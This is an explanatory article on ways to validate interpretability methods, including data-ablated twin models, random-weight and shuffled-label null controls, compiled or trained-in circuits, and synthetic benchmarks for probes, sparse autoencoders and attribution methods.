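# Data-ablated twin models as ground truth for validating interpretability methods

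## What interpretability methods claim, and how a pair of models can check them

Interpretability research examines the inside of a neural network to find out what the network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Researchers often report that a model contains some concept, such as falconry, but they rarely have an independent way to check. Data-ablated twin models are one proposed check. Developers train two models with the same architecture and training procedure. The full model's training data include a known body of knowledge, called the target knowledge, and the ablated model trains from scratch on the same data with that knowledge removed. A researcher then applies the same interpretability method to both. If the method tracks what the full model learned from the removed data, it should find the concept in the full model and not in the ablated one.

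The pair of models gives a ground truth, an answer that does not come from the method being tested. How far that answer can confirm or refute the method's claims depends on what the method measures.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

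A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes this procedure. A model f maps an input x to an output, producing activations f_l(x) at layer l. The researcher labels many inputs with a property z, such as whether the input concerns falconry, and trains a classifier g to predict z from f_l(x), leaving the model unchanged. The probe's score is usually the accuracy of g on inputs it was not trained on. A linear classifier also yields a direction in the space of activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses such directions to measure, for example, how a small step along the "striped" direction changes an image network's score for "zebra".

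A probe needs a concept that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active units from a large dictionary, and each unit is called a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard form. An encoder maps an activation vector x, with D numbers, to a vector z with M numbers, where M can be larger than D. A decoder maps z back to a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the loss

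L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction term, ‖x̂ − x‖², adds up the squared differences between the rebuilt numbers and the originals, and is zero only for a perfect copy. The sparsity penalty, ‖z‖₁, adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of z, so every active feature raises the loss and training pushes most entries to zero. The constant λ weights the penalty, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.

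This loss does not measure meaning. A researcher labels a feature afterwards by showing a language model texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and asking what the strong ones share. The reconstruction also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an SAE with 16 million features whose reconstructions, inserted into GPT-4, cut its performance to that of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

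Researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Peng and colleagues accept that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting concepts chosen beforehand, but recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A twin pair concerns a concept chosen beforehand, so it tests SAEs on the task they do worse at. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides.

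Attribution methods assign credit for a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds that matter here. Input attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. In occlusion, for example, a researcher covers a patch of an image with grey, runs the model again and records the change. Another method computes the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in each pixel or word. Training-data attribution scores how much each training example contributed to the model's behaviour. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher deletes one example, trains the model again and measures the difference. Doing this for every document in a large corpus is impractical, so most practical methods approximate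 it. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to estimate the effect without retraining.

### Why convincing output is weak evidence

For most models and most concepts, nobody knows what these methods should output. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that ground-truth explanations for language models often cannot be obtained, and that benchmarks built on human-written rationales cover few tasks. Researchers therefore judge a result by whether it looks right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, SAEs and attribution methods gave plausible results on networks with random weights.

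Kim and colleagues measured how much plausible explanations can mislead people. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that kept its accuracy must have relied on the picture. For two of the networks, fifty people studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an input-attribution method scores highest, and rated how much the network relied on the picture and on the caption. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment is a precursor of the twin pair because its networks differed by a controlled change in their training data.

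Predicting labels accurately is a stricter test than whether an explanation looks right, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the subject. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A passage on falconry contains words such as "hawk" and "glove", and the activations carry traces of those words. The probe can learn from its own training labels which words go with falconry, even if the model never learned anything about it. Automatic labels for SAE features have a similar weakness, because a feature that responds to birds of prey in general may fit the label "falconry" well on the texts a researcher uses.

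A better standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict which such edits would change the behaviour. SAEs and two other tools that read activations gave the agent no advantage over reading the transcript alone, although the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted the behaviour by fine-tuning. The measured effects of the edits are ground truth about which parts of a prompt matter, but not about what the training data put into the model, a question Karvonen and colleagues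 expressly leave aside.

### Four senses in which a concept can be present

"The model contains the concept" can mean at least four things:

- Text about the concept was in the training data.
- The model's behaviour shows the concept, for example in correct answers to questions about it.
- A probe or similar tool can decode the concept from the activations.
- The model uses the concept, so that changing the internal information changes the output.

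Decoding is the easiest of these to over-interpret. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", describes a minimal sense in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about. In that sense, every network's hidden layers represent its input, whatever the network has learned. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives exact definitions of the three terms in its title. Activations encode a property if the mutual information between the two exceeds some threshold. The property is decodable if a particular family of probes can recover it within a set error, and the probes may fail even when the activations contain the information. A classifier uses the property if intervening to set the property to different values changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. The paper proves that a property can be decodable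 but unused.

Experiments also show that decoding and visible behaviour can disagree. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had output a wrong one. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the information was "present but not used", which goes a little too far. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample, a model that always picks the first option while its score for the second option fully determines the correct answer. A probe then recovers the correct answer whenever the model is wrong, even though the information has reached the output scores.

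Probes can find information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It compared probes with patching, which replaces part of a model's activations and records how the output changes. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects changed predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

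Only an intervention can show that a model uses a property, but interventions have problems too. Researchers commonly remove the property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour suffers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach but also points out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a part that researchers disable. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the model never used the property.

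### What the pair fixes and what remains to check

A twin pair directly controls only whether the target text is present in the training data, and even that control is imperfect if the filter misses some of the text (leakage). Researchers need to check for the other kinds of presence in both models. They can test behaviour by asking each model questions about the target knowledge. This matters most for the ablated model, which may have learned part of that knowledge from related text (indirect evidence). If it answers as well as the full model, a probe that finds the concept in it may well be right. To test whether the models use the concept, researchers have to intervene on each model's activations.

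With those checks in hand, the possible outcomes fit in a small table:

| | Method detects the concept | Method does not detect the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Hit | Miss |
| Ablated model | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hit alone is weak evidence that a method works, because a method that reported every concept in every model would never miss. The method must also correctly reject the concept in the ablated twin. Until the behavioural test shows whether the full model learned the concept, a miss could mean either that the method failed or that the model saw too little target text to learn from it. One pair tested on one concept gives only one result for each model, so estimating error rates requires many concepts.

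A false alarm may be the fault of the interpretation rather than the probe. Suppose a probe decodes falconry from the ablated model. The result correctly shows that falconry is decodable, but it becomes false when a researcher offers it as evidence that the model learned about falconry from falconry texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between what a researcher measures and what the researcher claims among its failure modes. A twin pair makes the mismatch visible.

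Training-data attribution has no such gap, because its subject is the effect of training data. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) ask how much a group of training images, such as one artistic style, contributed to a generated picture. They call the ablated model, retrained without the group, the "natural gold standard", and define the group's influence as how well the full model explains the picture minus how well the ablated model explains it. They also explain that scores for single images generally can't be added up to get the group's influence, because the images interact. In their large-scale experiments, they retrain from an existing pretrained model, which takes less compute than training from scratch but only approximates it.

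### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a full model on a general corpus and an ablated model on the same corpus without its falconry texts. A researcher collects passages, half about falconry and half about other field sports, and trains a probe on each model's activations to tell the two kinds apart. The full model's probe is 90% accurate and the ablated model's probe is 86% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

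With only the full model, the researcher would report 90% and perhaps conclude that the model has a well-developed concept of falconry. But the ablated model, which was trained without any falconry texts, scores 36 points above chance, compared with 40 for the full model. Only 4 of the 40 points therefore depend on the falconry texts. The other 36 must come from other sources, such as the words of the passages, what both models learned about birds and hunting, and the probe's own training.

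How the case is counted in the table depends on the researcher's detection threshold. At 80% it counts as a hit and a false alarm, but at 88% it counts as a hit and a correct rejection, and the probe appears to make no errors. The scores should therefore appear alongside the table.

The 4-point gap may also be noise. If each accuracy comes from a separate set of 200 test passages, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so a gap of 4 could easily be chance. With 1,000 passages each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the gap is probably not chance. But however many passages are used, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points can also differ by a few points. Measuring that variation requires training a second full model and probing it in the same way.

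The choice of label also affects how much a probe's accuracy can differ between the two models. A probe can largely detect from the words alone whether a passage is about falconry. The truth of a statement about falconry is harder to get that way, so a probe for truth should score closer to 50% on the ablated model, leaving more room for the target text to improve accuracy.

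## Controls with no learning: random weights and shuffled labels

Training an ablated model from scratch takes about as much compute as training the full model. A comparison with a null model, in which a sound method should find nothing learned, takes less. The simplest null model has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. It has learned nothing, so whatever a method finds in it must come from the input, the architecture or the method itself.

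### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a much-cited early use of null models. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, both in steps from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time, and compared the network's saliency maps before and after. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

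The label-randomisation test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels, where a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but it could only guess on new images. As in a twin pair, the two networks are matched but have different training data. Unlike in a twin pair, shuffling destroys the link between images and labels for every class at once.

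Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM highlights regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the score of a class. Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, failed because its maps still looked plausible after randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that randomising the weights left these maps completely unchanged, but later corrected this to say that they change somewhat. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together, also failed.

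Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The other, Integrated Gradients, does the same with gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several rounds of randomisation, the bird in a test photograph was still recognisable in both kinds of map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the predicted class.

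Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of this. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is, and even a random gradient produces a map that shows the digit's shape. The architecture also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is uniform in flat areas and changes at edges, so a map can outline objects even when the network is untrained. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

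Passing these tests shows only that a method's output depends on the weights or the labels, not that the output is correct. A method that produced a meaningless scramble of the weights would still pass the random-weights test.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

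- the trained model;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer);
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looks the same twice.

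Their main measure was an auto-interpretability score, which is based on how well a written label predicts where a feature is active. A language model writes the label from the texts that activate the feature most strongly. It is then given passages with some tokens highlighted and uses only the label to judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that such scores distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

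The features from the random networks suggest why these networks score well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and was labelled accurately. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles a given word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still pick the word out. Some labels sounded sophisticated but were wrong. One feature's strongest examples were all the token "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but the language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

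Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the versions. For a feature's strongest examples, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training, only that a high average auto-interpretability score is not evidence that they do.

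For a twin pair, a feature for the word "falcon" is poor evidence of knowledge about falconry, since an SAE could find such a feature in a network that has learned nothing. A feature that responds to passages about training a hawk, regardless of their wording, would be better evidence.

### Why another comparison did separate them

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported a different result in a March 2025 update to *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. They trained SAEs on the randomly initialized and final versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model generally scored significantly higher, with one exception.

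Part of the explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Heap and colleagues used scores that involve no concept chosen in advance, so any regular pattern counts, including a single word. Many SAEBench scores start from labelled concepts. In sparse probing, for example, researchers choose the few features whose average activation differs most between two classes of text, such as biographies of people in different professions, and train a classifier on those features alone. If the model's activations hold little usable information about professions, no SAE can score well, so the score measures the model as well as the SAE. The benchmark's paper, *SAEBench* (2025), similarly reports that its concept-based scores followed different patterns in Pythia-160M than in the larger Gemma-2-2B, probably because the smaller model represents the concepts less well.

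Labelled concepts can't fully explain the disagreement, however. SAEBench also includes an auto-interpretability score, which is not the exception Karvonen and colleagues name, yet Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random versions of the same model, Pythia-1B. The two groups used different SAEs and different language models as judges, but neither tested whether those choices explain the different results.

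The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which involves training one probe per class, switching off the SAE features linked to one class, and checking whether that class's probe loses more accuracy than the others. Karvonen and colleagues note that the probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the changes are not comparable between models. They add that most of their metrics are meant for comparing different SAEs on one model. The same problem could arise in a twin pair if the ablated model's probes start from a lower accuracy than the full model's.

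### Random SAEs on a trained model

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the model alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from the trained models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but prevented parts of each SAE from learning freely. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: each feature writes to a fixed random direction, and only the conditions that activate it can be learned.
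- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to, and only its threshold and output direction can be learned.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each feature's direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.

If the usual scores measured how well an SAE has learned the model's features, fully trained SAEs should beat these baselines easily, but the gaps in the headline results are small. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test alters features to change one fact while leaving related facts alone, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

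These figures make the more severely restricted baselines look better than they are. In one comparison of reconstruction, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen decoder explained 79%, but the frozen decoder explained only 58% and the frozen encoder 60%. In causal editing, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and the frozen encoder scored 0.63. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

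The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training but is also the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start. Two unrelated random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. The sparse-probing result is harder to dismiss, because in one comparison even the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

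All three baselines use activations from a trained model, so they do not show that SAEs find concepts in models that lack them. If Gemma represents professions, a partly random SAE can preserve that information, and a classifier applied to its features will correctly detect it. The result undermines the further claim that the SAE has found the units in which the model stores the concept. In a twin pair, a partly random SAE could in principle produce both a hit and a correct rejection.

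Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, on synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models. They gave the SAEs the correct feature count and sparsity. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions the SAEs recovered were common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

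The target knowledge in a twin pair may well be rare in the training data, and SAEs tend to miss rare features. An SAE may therefore find no falconry feature in the full model even if the model has learned the subject well.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

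For the test, a researcher applies a method to the trained model and records a score T_obs, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then applies the method in the same way to B null models and records their scores, T_1 to T_B. The estimated p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Suppose the falconry probe from the earlier example scores 90% on the full model, and probes on 20 random networks score between 70% and 81%. None reaches 90%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one had reached 90%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. The added 1 means p can never be zero. With 20 null models the smallest possible value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

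The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 null models. In the first, probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on random versions of BERT. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random versions. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

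The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network. Because the null models shared the trained embeddings, this difference measures what training the later layers added. A comparison with fully random networks would also have included the effect of geographic information already in the embeddings.

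Researchers can also build null models by randomising one block of layers, randomly rotating the activations or using a partly trained checkpoint. Control tasks give each word a random label to test how much a probe can memorise.

### What rejecting the null models leaves open

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) argues that a method can reject every null case and still support too strong a claim. It illustrates the need for null cases with an example from physics, where a simplified description of a system is supposed to predict its own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly but contains no information, and it passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

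The argument that null cases are not sufficient is based on an experiment with SAEs trained on two Pythia models. The first test accepted a feature if some token was more than four times as common where the feature was active as overall. It rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The researchers then removed each of the features with the strongest associations from the model's activations. A feature passed this second test if removing it harmed predictions of its associated token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could compare with controls, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different associated token.

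The association is therefore informative, but in most cases this experiment did not confirm that the feature had the expected effect. Limitations of the experiment may explain some of the failures. The researchers tested it on directions chosen to affect a particular token. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but in the larger one these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the test could not validate the experiment there. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore does not treat a failure in one intervention as proof that a feature is irrelevant.

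### A random network lacks every concept at once

In the falconry example, the probe on the ablated model scored 86%. None of the same 20 random networks exceeded 81%, so the ablated model's p-value is also 0.048. The test therefore gives the same result for a model that was trained on falconry texts and one that was not. More random networks would lower both p-values equally, as long as none of the new scores reached 86%.

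A network with random weights has learned nothing about falconry, but it also hasn't learned grammar, bird names or any other subject. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the random one, training as a whole improved the score, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training did. A probe that responds to birds of prey in general could pass this test as easily as one that responds to falconry. Shuffling all the labels has the same limitation, and a partly trained checkpoint may have learned less about many subjects, not just falconry.

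Random networks can also differ from trained ones for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Heap and colleagues found that SAE measurements on random weights were closer to those on the trained model when the random weights matched the trained ones in scale than when they were the original starting weights. They suspect that the size of the weights explains this. An ablated twin is trained the same way as the full model and learns most of the same things, so a method can only separate the two by detecting effects of the removed texts or chance differences between training runs.

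## Models and data built so that the right answer is known

Tests on random networks can reveal a method's false positives, but they can't show whether the method finds structure that is present. To test that, researchers have to put known structure into a model or dataset. They have done so in four ways: writing a known computation into a network, generating activations from known features, altering training data so that a classifier must use a known cue, and computing reference features from labels. Building more of the system makes the right answer more certain but makes the system less like an ordinary model.

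### Circuits written or trained into a network

A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) started with the circuit and derived the network from it. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do.

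One program computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation. Here one node, is_x, marks each letter as "x" or not, and another averages those marks over the positions so far.
2. List the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
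3. Translate each node into a block of weights. An operation on one position at a time becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions in the activations for each variable, at right angles to those of every other variable.
6. Assemble the weight matrices.

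The compiled model's activations have 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds the running fraction. A researcher can therefore check exactly whether a method locates is_x. But a probe could decode the same property earlier, from the encoding of the letter.

The computation of a compiled model is known with certainty, but the network is unlike a trained one because most of its weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more like trained ones by training a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original model had a separate direction for each position a number could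 move to, while the compressed one apparently stored the position as a single number. The compiler's description no longer matched the compressed model exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow a prescribed circuit. They patched one component of the network with its activations from a second input, made the same swap in the compiled model, and trained the network until the two models' outputs agreed. An earlier version of this training swapped only components in the circuit, so components outside it could still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues also required that the network still give the correct answer when any component outside the circuit is swapped. They trained their 16 main models until every validation example passed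 both tests. The full collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

The weights of these networks look much more natural than those of compiled models. For the "x" program, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16 for the trained-in model and 6.87 for the compiled model, where zero would mean identical distributions.

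Circuits are also harder to find in the trained models than in the compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a method that works backwards through a network and deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen part of the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen part outside it. ACDC scored at least as well on the compiled version as on the trained one in almost all cases when the parts were components, and in all but five when they were connections. Testing only on compiled models would therefore tend to overstate how well the method works.

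Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. On the 16 trained-in models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. The planting procedure may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, so the ranking might not hold on ordinary networks. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also relies on gradients, but it did about as well as ACDC.

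The planted circuits also may not produce the models' outputs on their own. Gupta and colleagues checked them with interventions not used in training. Replacing the activations of one component outside the circuit with their average had almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes affected the output, and in one model it could change every answer. When they replaced the activations of all the outside components with their averages at once, the "x" model almost never came within 0.05 of the right fraction, though it came within 0.25 in 84% of cases. Such drastic interventions can disrupt any network, so these results don't prove that the circuits are wrong.

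These experiments do not show that a high score carries over to a large language model. Each network is tiny and performs one task. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on these networks, because the networks contain too few features.

### Activations generated from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, test SAEs without any language model. They generate the activations themselves, from 16,384 "true" features in a space of 768 dimensions. Having more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it means that the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Each activation vector is

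a = b + Σ c_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength, which is zero when the feature is off, and b is a constant.

The generator draws a random number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together. The generator then applies a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be on only if its parent, "dog", is on. Each parent can have at most one child on at a time. On average, about 34 features are on.

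A researcher can now measure directly whether an SAE has found the true features. For each SAE feature, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso identified the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the SAE feature predicted when the true feature was on. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. In this design, the first 128 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512, and so on. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they had labels and individually tuned thresholds.

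The SAEs were deliberately limited to 4,096 features each, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. This explains part of their difficulty, since an SAE that is too small can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several true features into one. However, SAEs with the correct number of features also had poor recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler synthetic test.

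The most informative failure was that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than any other design but did poorly at recovering the true features. An ordinary SAE computes all its features' strengths in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, picks the best fit for what remains, and repeats this a fixed number of times. To find out why these SAEs failed, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the true directions overlap more. The other designs' reconstructions got worse. The Matching Pursuit SAEs' reconstructions got better even as their match with the true features declined, so reconstruction error alone would have suggested that they were improving. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to copy the activations without learning the features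 that had produced them.

There is some evidence that these results carry over to language models, where Matryoshka SAEs also do well on the concept-based tests in SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern. But researchers already knew the language-model results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The synthetic pattern also held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy. The explanation based on overlap comes only from the synthetic data, because nobody can control superposition in this way in a language model. The benchmark also assumes that every concept is a direction, so it can show that SAEs fail even when this is true, but it can't establish whether it is true of real models.

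### Images and text with a planted cue

The older tests of input attribution use an ordinary network and change its training data. Yang and Kim (2019) introduced one such benchmark, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appeared in each of ten scenes, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another, with the same architecture, to name the scene.

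Yang and Kim checked what each network relied on. With the objects removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels more credit in the object network. The model contrast score measures the difference:

MCS = G(object network) − G(scene network)

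Here G is the average attribution of the object's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, over images that the network classifies correctly. Taking a difference keeps a method from scoring well by giving every pixel zero attribution. Such a method would correctly rate the object as unimportant to the scene network, but its contrast score would be zero.

The concept-direction method of Kim and colleagues had the highest contrast, with GradCAM close behind. In a second experiment, the researchers trained ten scene networks on data with dogs in anywhere from one to all ten scene classes. The more classes contained dogs, the less a dog helped to identify the scene. The same two methods tracked this change closely, whereas Guided Backprop's maps barely changed and always showed the dog's outline.

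BAM, like a twin pair, compares two networks, but its networks are trained on the same images with different labels. Both also start from the same pretrained network. The scene network may well still recognise dogs, so the score tests whether the dog affects the network's answer, not whether the network has learned about dogs.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) objected that a scene classifier can ignore a pasted object that predicts the label, because the background alone is enough. This is possible in principle, but Yang and Kim had measured how much their classifier relied on the object. When dogs appeared in only one scene class, removing them cut accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%.

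Zhou and colleagues designed their own test to rule the problem out. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted them. They then added a cue, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images with a positive label. A classifier that ignores the cue can only guess, so one with nearly perfect accuracy must be using it. The share of attribution that falls in the region of the cue should then be close to 1:

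Attr% = (sum of |s_i| over pixels in the region) / (sum of |s_i| over all pixels)

where s_i is the score of pixel i. The region has to include every place where a cue could appear, because a network can also learn from a cue's absence.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On these, none of the five saliency methods consistently scored close to 100%. The best, SHAP, estimates a pixel's contribution by comparing many combinations of visible and hidden pixels. It averaged 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction.

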